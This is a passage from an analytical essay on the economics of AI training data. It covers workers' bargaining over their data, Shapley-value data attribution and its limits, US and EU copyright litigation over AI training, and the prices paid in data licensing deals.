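Individual ownership lets workers take their data with them if they and the firm cannot agree. Showing more knowledge can then only raise a worker's later pay, so workers have no reason to hide what they know. But each worker bargains assuming that all the others will reach a deal. If the stronger worker leaves, the firm can build only an AI of quality 32 from the weaker worker's records. Output is then 32 in the empty post and 40 in the other, for a total of 72 instead of 180. The stronger worker gets half of the 108 difference,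 which is 54. If the weaker worker leaves, the firm still has the stronger worker's records, the AI fills the empty post at 80, and output stays at 180, so the weaker worker gets nothing. Together they earn 54, less than the 70 they would have earned under a ban.

The same problem arises whenever workers' records can substitute for one another. If the records are added to the training data one set at a time, their contributions sum to the AI's full value, but each set contributes less the later it is added. When the firm negotiates with each worker separately, it pays for every set as if it were the last one added, so the payments together are based on less than the full value. This is why the ten specialists with similar records collected so little when each sold alone.

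It can leave every worker worse off than if the AI had never existed. Suppose three workers all have a skill of 100 and the AI can learn as much from any one of them as from all three. If any one of them leaves, the firm still has an AI of quality 80, so each wage is 0.5 × (100 − 80), or 10, the same as if the firm owned all the data. Even if workers could take the entire gain from every deal, they would earn 20 each, compared with 100 without AI. Cullen and colleagues prove the same for any group of three or more workers with equal skills and perfectly interchangeable data. Acemoglu and colleagues consider nine policies, including intellectual property protection for workers' expertise, which would be worth very little to workers in this position if each licensed separately.

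Collective ownership weakens the firm's fallback because, if the workers refuse together, the firm has no staff or data and produces nothing. The group can claim half of 180, which is 90, instead of half of the 140 the firm would produce without AI, which is 70. The firm also gets 90 instead of 70. It would get more by owning the AI outright if its workers kept sharing everything, but it might prefer to deal with the group if they had learned to hide their knowledge.

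Joint refusal has this effect only if it covers the data. If the workers went on strike but the firm kept the AI, the firm would still produce 80 in each post, or 160 in total. The workers would bargain over the remaining 20 and get 10, no more than they earn separately. If they stayed at work on the old terms and withheld only their data, they would bargain over the extra 40 the AI could add. They would get half of that plus their old wages of 70, for a total of 90, the same as from a complete walkout. For an ordinary union, then, a claim over work data could be worth more than a larger strike fund. US law generally gives employees no explicit right to such data, so workers would have to win one through contracts or legislation.

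Cullen and colleagues treat the group as one bargainer with no internal conflict, though they acknowledge that real groups would have some. They mention an equal split as one pay rule, which would give each worker in the example 45. The stronger worker, whose records matter most, would earn 50 under a ban and 54 under individual ownership, and so would have good reason to leave the group. A split of 54 and 36 would avoid this and still leave the weaker worker better off than under any of the other arrangements. But the group would have to agree on who the stronger worker was, which could be difficult because most of the workers in the survey believed they had client and project knowledge that their firm's documents lacked. That belief may also explain why individual ownership was popular, since it suits anyone who expects to be the stronger worker.

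### Data that reveals other people

One person's data can also lower the price of another's by revealing things about that other person. Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar analysed this effect in *Too Much Data* (2022), which is about online platforms and their users' privacy. When people resemble or know one another, a platform can learn about one of them from data that the others share. Someone the platform already knows a lot about has less privacy to protect, and so will accept less for their own data.

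Suppose someone would want a payment of 10 to let a platform learn their habits. If their friends' data already reveals four-fifths of those habits, refusing protects only the last fifth, so they may settle for 2. Selling their data then helps the platform guess their friends' habits more accurately. As a result, prices are too low and people share too much, sometimes so much that closing the market would make society better off. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

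In *Labor as Capital*, colleagues' data lowers the firm's need for a worker's records, while in *Too Much Data* it lowers the person's own reason to refuse. A worker can face both effects at once. If all of a nurse's colleagues have let an AI company record their ward rounds, the company needs less from the nurse, who may also see little point in being the only one to object.

Neither effect depends on the buyer being an employer. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy* (2025) argues more broadly that competition among writers, artists, programmers and researchers pushes the price of what they produce towards zero, because information is cheap to copy and hard to keep from people who have not paid. It concludes that these workers would do better to negotiate with AI companies as a group.

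### Rivals, teamwork and borrowed ability

In the theory, a worker without a deal earns nothing. Real workers can look for another job, and an employer without a copy of their skill would pay for all of it. If a rival without AI offered the stronger worker 45, the worker could take that instead of the 10 that the firm with the AI offers. How long this protection lasts depends on how many employers have comparable systems. If every firm in the industry had a copy of the worker's knowledge, they would all make much the same offer.

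The theory also assumes that either the worker or the AI does the job, so the AI never makes a skilled worker better. In practice many people work with an AI assistant, and their wage depends on how much more the pair produces than the firm could get without the worker. If the stronger worker produced 120 with the AI's help, the wage would be 0.5 × (120 − 80), or 20. That is twice the wage of 10, but the pair would have to produce 180 to bring the wage back to 50. Workers can become considerably more productive with AI and still lose pay if the AI improves the firm's alternative by more than it improves their work.

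The whole case for collective ownership depends on the most doubtful assumption, that the firm's AI is useless without its workers' data. After a refusal, a firm might keep some of the AI's ability because nobody can remove what the AI has learned, or because the firm can buy a general-purpose model trained elsewhere. Suppose it could still produce 60 in each post either way. A joint refusal would then leave it with 120, and the two workers together would get 0.5 × (180 − 120), or 30. In this example, they earn more than the original 70 only if the firm could produce less than 20 per post after a refusal. A ban on using work data would not bring back the old wages either, since the firm could still use the bought-in model.

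Cullen and colleagues expect firms to keep needing their workers' records, because general models lack knowledge of a particular company's products, clients and procedures. They argue that even a very capable AI would probably learn these faster from experienced people than on its own. If they are right, an organised workforce keeps some bargaining power, but only over the part of the job that a purchased model cannot already do.

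## Measuring a contribution: Shapley values and their limits

The bargaining examples so far have assumed that everyone knows what a model would be worth without a particular person's records, but developers and contributors rarely do. Computer scientists have several ways to estimate it, and some hope the estimates will be used to pay people. But the two best-known measures, leave-one-out value and the Shapley value, can give very different answers. The Shapley value looks fairer but is the worse guide to what a buyer will pay.

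### Leaving one person out

A contributor's leave-one-out value is how much worse a model becomes when the developer retrains it without that person's data. In the example of the ten specialists, removing one set of records lowered the model's value from 100 to 98, so each specialist has a leave-one-out value of 2. The ten values add up to 20, but the records together add 60 to the model's value. The specialists provide the other 40 jointly, so the model doesn't lose it when only one of them leaves.

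When contributions depend on each other, leave-one-out values give too much credit instead of too little. Suppose a surgical model is worth 60 with records from both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and worth nothing with records from only one of them. Each has a leave-one-out value of 60, so the values add up to twice what the model is worth.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and credit each of them with whatever the model gains when they arrive. Then do the same for every possible order of arrival and take the average. For n contributors, the value of contributor i is

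φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other contributors, including the empty group. V(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data, |S| is the number of people in the group, and n! is the number of orders in which n people can arrive. The first bracket is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

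Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, list four conditions (axioms) that only this formula satisfies together:

- Null player: someone whose data never changes the model's value gets zero.
- Symmetry: two people whose data always has the same effect get the same value.
- Linearity: if a model's score is the sum of its scores on several tests, a person's value is the sum of their values on those tests.
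- Efficiency: everyone's values add up to the full value that the data creates.

Symmetry and efficiency are enough to settle both examples. The ten specialists get 6 each, and the surgeon and the anaesthetist get 30 each. However, all four conditions concern how to divide credit, and none depends on what anyone could get by walking away.

### Credit and price

Suppose a model is worth 60 if it has learned from the notes of at least one of n experts, and nothing otherwise. With two or more experts, each has a leave-one-out value of 0, because the model is still worth 60 without that expert's notes. The Shapley value averages what each expert adds over every order in which the experts could join. Only the first to join adds value, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 60/n.

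That calculation shares the whole 60 among the experts, but their notes are worth nothing in this example until a developer trains a model on them. If the developer counts as a player too, an expert adds 60 only when the developer arrives first and that expert arrives second. With n experts, the chance of this is 1/(n + 1) × 1/n, so each expert gets 60/(n(n + 1)). Two experts get 10 each and the developer gets 40. Ninety-nine experts get 0.6 between them and the developer gets 59.4. If the experts bargain as one bloc, there are only two players and the bloc gets 30.

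Economists also use a harsher test, the core, which contains the divisions that no group of players could improve on by leaving and working on their own. If one of two experts received 5, the developer and the other expert would share 55. They could have 60 without that person, so they would do better to leave. The same reasoning rules out any payment to either expert, so the only division in the core gives the developer everything. If the experts form a single bloc, any split between the bloc and the developer is in the core, and the result depends on who bargains better.

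| Experts | Leave-one-out value, each | Shapley value, data only, each | Shapley value with the developer, each | Payment in the core, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, or one bloc | 60 | 60 | 30 | Anything from 0 to 60 |
| Two, separate | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 99, separate | 0 | 0.61 | 0.006 | 0 |

The bargaining formula gives the same result as the core. A developer that already has one expert's notes gains nothing from the other's, so the price is g × (60 − 60), or zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, reject leave-one-out value because it does not meet their conditions for fairness. But leave-one-out value is close to what matters to a buyer who bargains with people one at a time. The data-only Shapley value is more useful to a bloc that has already won some money and has to divide it.

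Free material makes the difference between credit and price even larger. If a public textbook teaches the model as much as either of two experts, the data-only calculation credits the textbook and each expert with 20. But the developer can use the textbook for free, so it has no reason to pay the experts.

### Estimating the values

The Shapley formula requires a separate model for every possible group of contributors. With 20 contributors there are 1,048,576 groups, and each extra person doubles the number. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed faster approximations. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of contributors. For each order, their program adds the contributors' data one by one, retrains the model each time and records the gain. Once new data barely changes the result, it stops retraining and starts again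 with another order. It then averages each contributor's gains across the orders.

This worked on small models. Using records from the UK Biobank, a large health database, Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the patients with the lowest values made cancer predictions more accurate. They also calculated values for whole health centres, and Nottingham's was clearly negative for predicting colon cancer. They suspected that its patients were unusual, because age was the best predictor in the general population but Nottingham's patients with and without the disease were of similar ages. A payment scheme that strictly followed the values would have charged the centre for taking part.

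Nobody can retrain a large language model thousands of times to settle a fee. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls the computation infeasible even for moderately sized models. Wang and colleagues add that the scores are unstable because training involves chance, and that the scores describe an average over many possible models instead of the one the developer sells.

Wang and colleagues therefore calculate credit while the model trains. At every small step of training, their method compares the nudge that an example gives the model's parameters with the nudge that would improve the model's answer to a chosen test question:

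credit for one step = step size × overlap between the two nudges

The overlap is positive when the nudges point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Adding up the credit from every step gives an approximate Shapley value for that training run. The simplest version takes barely longer than ordinary training. A more precise version, which accounts for similar examples in the same step, takes about twice as long.

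Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. About 16 percent of the training texts had negative values, and a model trained without them reached the same error in about a quarter fewer steps. The scores clearly carry some information about data quality. But at each step the method starts from a model that has already learned from everyone, so it does not estimate what the developer would have had without a given contributor, which is the fallback a price depends on.

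Influence functions are another shortcut. They estimate how a finished model's answer would change if one training example had counted for slightly less, which approximates a leave-one-out value without retraining. But *Where Did It Go Wrong?* calls their computing and memory requirements prohibitive, because they involve storing and handling a very long list of numbers for each training example.

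### How far to trust the estimates

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the right examples. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the model with the full data got right, they examined the ten training sentences each method ranked as most influential.

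For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of those sentences were of the kind the researchers had removed. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent on one collection of texts and 26 percent on Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were related to the question. A sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France may still help a model name the French capital. This accuracy is good enough for finding out why a model made a mistake, but not for deciding whom to pay, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation.

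Their models were tiny by current standards, but the project still took 1,730 hours of computing on specialised chips. Larger models have not given much better results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Even exact leave-one-out values change a good deal when a developer retrains on the same data with different random choices.

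Estimates also depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some methods used the small changes that examples make to parameters, while others used the model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only between methods of the same type. Between types it was mostly below 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

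The comparison doesn't show which methods are right. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method to suit their claim. In a dispute over pay, the developer and the contributors could each hire a competent expert and get very different numbers.

### One book and 0.06 percent

Meta has used a measurement of this kind in court. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued the company for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. An expert witness for Meta said a single book changed a model's scores on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already claimed that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough for it to matter", a remark that the Data Leverage Blog examined in September 2024.

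Critics replied that such a figure depends on the size of the model, the length of its training and the choice of benchmark, and that chance differences between training runs make small effects hard to measure. The figure looks like an upper limit on an effect too small for the experiment to detect. It can't be a book's share of the credit, because Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used, contains nearly 200,000 books, and at 0.06 percent each, their shares would add up to about 120 times the total credit.

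Setting a price would also require converting benchmark scores into money, and nobody knows the conversion rate. Meta has estimated that generative AI will bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Taking 0.06 percent of the lower figure would make one book worth $276 million, which is absurd. But a tiny effect on a general benchmark doesn't show that a book is worth nothing.

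The critics' more important objection was that the number is based on every author negotiating alone. They suggested valuing the combined data of groups that might plausibly bargain together, such as an industry or several firms. One Meta employee called books as a group the "best resources we can think of", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that a pirated library already contained most of the works on offer from certain publishers. This gave it a better alternative to a deal, even though the books were as useful as before.

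Researchers have detected the effect of individual books with narrower tests. In one experiment, they gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models passages from 12,916 books and asked them to fill in a missing name. The models did better on books that were in Books3, especially the less popular ones. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a reply to that research, objects that the task shows memorisation and not performance that anyone should care about. The objection is reasonable if the result is used to set licence fees, since few customers need a model to guess names in novels. The larger improvement on less popular books still fits the economics of substitutes, because a book's own text makes more difference when the web has few reviews and summaries of it.

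Models memorise some books much more than others. Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel but only a tiny fraction as much of a book by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, according to Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (2025) notes that researchers may need thousands of attempts to obtain 50 tokens, so their success shows that the model memorised the text but not that ordinary users would see it. Even if a model recited a whole book, that would not show how much the book had improved its other answers.

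### Copies, rewrites and the choice of test

If people were paid according to data-only Shapley values, some would try to cheat. For example, suppose two experts have interchangeable notes and get 30 each. If one opens a second account and uploads the same notes again, there appear to be three experts, each owed 20, so the cheat collects 40. With nine accounts, the cheat would collect 54 and the honest expert 6.

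Uploading the notes as two halves that are useful only together lowers the cheat's total from 30 to 20. Each half gets only 10 because the other expert's complete notes usually arrive before the second half does. The cheat gains from splitting the notes only if each part is useful by itself.

Counting the developer as a player removes the reward for copying in this example. The cheat gets 10 with one account, 10 with two and 9 with three, because each fake account makes experts look more plentiful and so lowers the value of every account. But the first fake account still cuts the honest expert's value from 10 to 5, so whoever runs a scheme would need to check identities and look for duplicates.

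A developer could also dilute people's credit. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite training texts, then ranked about 320,000 texts, including the originals, by their influence on the new versions. The original ranked first after a light paraphrase and around 32nd after heavy rewriting. For a new text on a similar topic, it ranked around 140th, while a method based on shared words ranked it near 21,000th. Wang and colleagues conclude that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. But their more precise method also spreads credit among similar texts. If a developer trained on an expert's notes and nine close rewrites it had made, the expert might get only about a tenth of the credit, because the calculation ignores who wrote the material first.

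The choice of test matters just as much. Ghorbani and Zou point out that data has no universal value, since a patient's record may be useful for predicting one disease and useless for another. A pathologist's cases will look almost worthless if the developer tests its model on general knowledge.

A carelessly made test can also distort the results. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to test data and found that the Shapley values of the training data shrank towards zero. Fewer examples had a positive value, which could change who gets paid. If all the values had simply shrunk in the same proportion, each contributor's share of a fixed sum would have stayed the same. Shen and colleagues worked with simple models that classify a new case by its nearest neighbours in the data, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. Their proposed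 correction requires results from the clean test, which a contributor may never see.

### Who can run the calculation

To check a developer's figures, a contributor would need the training data, the model's parameters, the test questions and a lot of computing power. If the credit was calculated during training, they would also need access to the training as it happened, or saved copies of the model from different stages. The developer has all of this. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as still largely unsolved and notes that commercial services do not disclose their training data.

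Outsiders can sometimes find signs that a model was trained on particular material. When researchers tested whether GPT-4o recognised paywalled books from the technical publisher O'Reilly, it scored 82 percent on a scale where guessing gives 50. Such a test may help a publisher argue that a developer used its books, but it doesn't show how much the books were worth.

An independent appraiser could reduce this disadvantage. The Data Leverage Blog has proposed that a consortium of publicly run AI labs could improve the pricing of data. Such a lab could, for example, train one model with a profession's records and one without them, and publish the difference in their performance. The profession would have a number that the developer had not chosen. However, that number would describe only the lab's model. A commercial developer with better alternatives to the records might lose much less by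 doing without them.

### Whether measurement helps people bargain

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy*, Vincent and colleagues call for better valuation tools so that both information producers and AI companies can estimate what new information is worth. Such tools could prevent some negotiations from failing. Suppose a group believes its records add 60 to a model's value and asks for 30, but the records add only 20. The developer will refuse to pay more than 20, and both sides will gain nothing, although a price of 10 would have benefited both.

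Measurement could also help a group divide its winnings. In the earlier example of collective ownership, two workers with skills of 100 and 40 won 90 between them. By the same reasoning, the stronger worker would have won 90 as the only member and the weaker worker 36. Averaging what each adds over the two orders of joining gives them Shapley values of 72 and 18. The stronger worker would have good reason to stay in the group, but the weaker one would get less than the 20 they would have earned under a ban on using work data. The weaker worker might well prefer the 54 and 36 suggested earlier, or an equal split, and the formula cannot settle which idea of fairness the group should adopt.

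The argument against relying on valuation is that it doesn't change the imbalance of power. If a developer can lawfully use a book without permission, proof that the book improved its model gives it no reason to pay. Wührl and colleagues want creators, users and companies to negotiate what attribution should achieve in each field, but they also observe that large platforms can change terms in their favour and have refused to negotiate even in response to legislation. Accurate figures could even weaken people who bargain alone, since many would learn that removing their work has no detectable effect. Valuation is therefore most useful to a group that can already withhold something, because it helps the group decide how much to ask for.

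Some contributors care more about recognition than money. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence can sometimes pay people without tracing individual answers to their sources, but an expert can build a reputation only if others know which ideas were theirs. An attribution method that reliably named a few relevant sources could be valuable to these contributors, even if it were far too rough to divide a fee.

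## What people can legally refuse and what licences pay

If a developer can't reach a deal with the author of a published work, its alternatives depend largely on the law. Suppose training on a medical textbook would make a model worth $100,000 more, and a shop sells the book for $80. If the developer needs permission, it loses that $100,000 gain when the author refuses, and splitting the gain equally would give the author $50,000. If the developer can lawfully buy a copy and train on it, it has no reason to pay the author more than $80, even though the training adds just as much value.

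### Rights over works, records and likenesses

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not facts, methods or a general style. A physiotherapist can therefore stop others from copying the text of an exercise guide, but can't stop them from teaching the exercises. A developer that wants the method can look for it in another book or pay someone to write a new description. Copyright helps an expert to refuse only when the developer has to copy that expert's own work to get the knowledge.

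Employees usually lack even this right. Under the US rule on works made for hire, the employer is the legal author of whatever staff write as part of their jobs. A hospital would normally own the reports a salaried pathologist writes, and could license them without asking the pathologist. Freelancers generally keep their copyright unless they sign it away.

Other laws cover some of what is left. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people some control over information that identifies them, including a right to have it deleted in some circumstances. But a company can often remove the names and still use what the records teach, since a log of how an engineer traced a fault is just as instructive without the engineer's name. Many US states let people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. Those laws could help someone whose employer cloned their voice, but not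 a support agent whose way of calming customers ends up in a chatbot.

People may also feel unable to use the rights they have. Ajunwa (2025), in *AI and Captured Capital*, cites five film extras who told a reporter they had little choice about letting studios scan their bodies. She argues that employers pay workers for their services but never for their data, and suggests three remedies: giving workers a stake in the gains from automation, letting them license their data to firms, and making firms pay into a fund for a guaranteed income.

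In Cullen and colleagues' theory, wages can include a payment for training data only if both sides foresee the AI when they agree on pay. An office worker who wrote emails in 2005 could hardly have asked for extra money in case a language model learned from them. This weakens an employer's argument that wages already cover everything its staff produce.

### Fair use at the end of 2026

Most US disputes over AI training depend on fair use, a rule that lets people copy copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, is more likely to be fair.

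In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that developers' training on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, which would leave the textbook author with a claim to no more than the shop price. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he analysed Anthropic's library of pirated books separately from the training. He did not excuse the piracy. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, where Meta's expert put one book's effect at less than 0.06 percent, Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that one of the two judges said such copying would often be illegal.

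Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record that it also requires Anthropic to delete data, but deleting files doesn't change a model already trained on them. Authors who had hoped for a ruling that developers must pay for training didn't get one, and under the judge's reasoning a developer that had bought every book would have owed nothing.

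On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. The decision was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it had refused ROSS a licence and that ROSS then got the material through a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*.

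The contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. The "great" passages were most often those Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. ROSS therefore copied the editors' judgement about which passage supports which point, as well as their wording.

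In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges found the headnotes original enough for copyright. They also found the copying unfair because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Some law firms had already switched to ROSS.

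The ruling may do little for people whose work goes into a general chatbot. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the decision that ROSS's system didn't generate text and competed with the copied product more directly than the chatbots in other suits do. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have built its product from the roughly ten million copyright-free court opinions it already had. If so, the cost of doing that would have capped any licence fee. The ruling was a win for Thomson Reuters, as the editors who wrote the headnotes had no claim of their own.

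### The suits against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing a larger test, a group of about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. He had not ruled by late November. Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

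One dispute in the briefs is whether existing licences are evidence of a market for training material. If developers already pay for such material, copying it without payment looks like lost income for the owner, which weighs against fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the publishers, argues that the market for such licences is robust. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that developers bought these licences to get access to material or to avoid lawsuits, so the deals do not establish a wider market. He also argues that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported that the district court in the ROSS case had counted lost data-licensing opportunities against the start-up. A developer that signs a licence as a precaution may therefore strengthen the next owner's case.

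The publishers and authors also rely on market dilution, the theory that large amounts of AI-written work can reduce an author's sales even if none of it copies that author's books. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, opposes the theory on behalf of Authors Alliance. She argues that authors also need fair use because they build on earlier works, and that courts would not limit the new rule to AI. Sag thinks individual rights are a poor fit for a collective harm.

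This disagreement matters a great deal for bargaining power because removing one book makes almost no difference to how well a model competes with authors, although removing all of them might make a large difference. If courts reject market dilution, they may leave authors without a remedy for the loss they are most likely to suffer, but if courts accept it, each author could claim for harm that their own book did almost nothing to cause.

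EU law gives owners a simpler way to refuse. Developers can copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't opted out. For online material, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Owners don't have to prove any harm, but they can't use the opt-out against research organisations mining for scientific purposes. The opt-out also doesn't affect copies a developer has already made, and the owner is often a publisher or an employer.

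### What developers pay

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort data deals by how the parties set the price. Their record comes from public announcements, company filings and press reports, so it leaves out most private deals.

| Pricing method | What the buyer pays for | Reported examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per item | Each book, song, image or minute of video | HarperCollins books, $5,000 a title; independent music, €0.30 to €2 a track; Freepik images, 2 to 4 cents each; video, $1 to $4 a minute |
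| Whole collection | Access to an archive or feed for a set period | News Corp and OpenAI, more than $250 million over five years; Reddit and Google, about $60 million a year; Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, at least $16 million a year |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of existing data | Scale AI's annotation platforms |
| Commission | New material made to order | Mercor, which connects AI labs with experts, about $450 million in annualised revenue in 2025 |
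| Exchange | Nothing in cash, since users give up rights to their data in return for a free or cheap service | Reddit users' posts |

Free public collections, such as the Common Crawl archive of web pages, hold all these prices down, because a developer can always use them instead.

Being paid partly in credits for the buyer's AI models may weaken a seller's bargaining position. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in such credits. As a publisher builds those models into its own systems, switching to another supplier becomes more expensive, and the publisher has more to lose if talks over the next contract fail.

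News Corp has also shown how nonrivalry can help a seller. According to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), it agreed in 2026 to let Meta use its content in AI products for up to $50 million a year. That is about as much as OpenAI pays. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the OpenAI deal as exclusive, but any exclusivity it contained did not prevent News Corp from licensing its content to Meta.

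### Who gets the money

HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. An author got $2,500 for a book that may have taken years to write, although the licence was not exclusive and required no further work from the author. News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users received nothing from those companies' deals.

HarperCollins's deal is one of 24 that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, of which they found that only 7 paid the original creators. That count may make creators' position look somewhat worse than it is, because the other 17 are not all clear cases of creators going unpaid. They list creators' pay as unclear for three, including Taylor & Francis's licence for academic books and journals, and as partial for Shutterstock's deals, which pay creators through a royalty fund. They also include a takeover of a software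 company and a free public dataset, where paying creators is hardly an issue. Still, the companies that sold the largest content licences on the list shared none of the money with the people who wrote the material.

The French newspaper *Le Monde* is an exception, giving its journalists 25 percent of the revenue from its deals with OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this share to union leverage. French law probably helped too, because it entitles journalists to a fair share of what publishers receive under their special right over online reuse of news. The journalists only had to negotiate with their own employer, which depended on them for the next day's paper, and did not have to show how much any article had improved a model. *Le Monde* has not disclosed the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much a typical reporter receives.

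Individual creators rarely negotiate with AI labs because their work is usually worth less to a lab than a contract would cost. If drawing up and checking a contract costs a lab $5,000, it will not license a blog that would add $2,000 to its model's value, even if the blogger asks for very little. A platform that can license a million blogs in one contract avoids the cost of a separate contract for each, and it can keep the saving if the bloggers have already accepted its terms.

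### From archives to live feeds

More of the money in publishers' AI licensing deals is going to retrieval, in which a model looks up current material while answering a question. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) covers deals logged by Rob Kelly, who hosts a programme about media and AI. Kelly found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training rights, whereas roughly 40 to 50 percent now emphasise training. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a deal can include training without emphasising it, so the real shift may be smaller than it looks.

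A feed gives its owner more lasting leverage than an archive. Suppose a newspaper's archive adds 50 to the value of a model and each year's new reporting adds 10 while it is current, with gains split equally. The newspaper can sell the archive for 25, but it can charge nothing more for that model at renewal because the model has already learned from the archive. It can charge 5 every year for the feed, so after five years the feed has earned as much as the archive, and the newspaper can keep selling it. If talks fail, the newspaper can cut off access to the feed the same day, without having to remove anything from the model's weights.

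The archive can regain some value when the developer trains a new model. But the newspaper can charge again only if the developer needs permission for the new training and can't get a similar result from the old model's outputs.

Newer contracts also reduce the need to price every future use at the start. Tobitt reports that in 2026 Amazon agreed to pay Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, according to use. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a quote-request button in the chatbot's answer, so someone looking for a plumber can become a lead for Yelp. Reach and Yelp can both earn more if people use the AI products more than expected.

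A feed still has competitors, because copyright doesn't cover the facts in a news story and a developer refused by one newspaper can often turn to another that reported the same events. A feed gives the most bargaining power when few others produce the same material, as with a specialist's daily readings of a market. That power belongs to whoever controls the feed. Reddit can charge Google every year because users keep writing, but a single user who stopped would not affect the price.

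### Company files and reporters' notes

A published article shows the result of someone's work, while internal messages show how they did it. The Chinese news agency 财联社 gives the example of a website fault in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). The help-desk ticket describes the problem, the engineers discuss possible causes in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code archive shows the change that fixed the fault. An AI agent can learn how to do the job from the combined records.

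Demand for such files has grown quickly. According to the same report, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chats, documents and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a start-up, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another company. Warmly's founder refused. Protege, which helps companies sell data, handled at least $100 million of deals between the start of 2026 and mid-August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Brokers have offered other companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Those figures come from sales pitches, so companies may receive less. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes one founder who closed a crypto start-up, got about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000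 for its workspace data.

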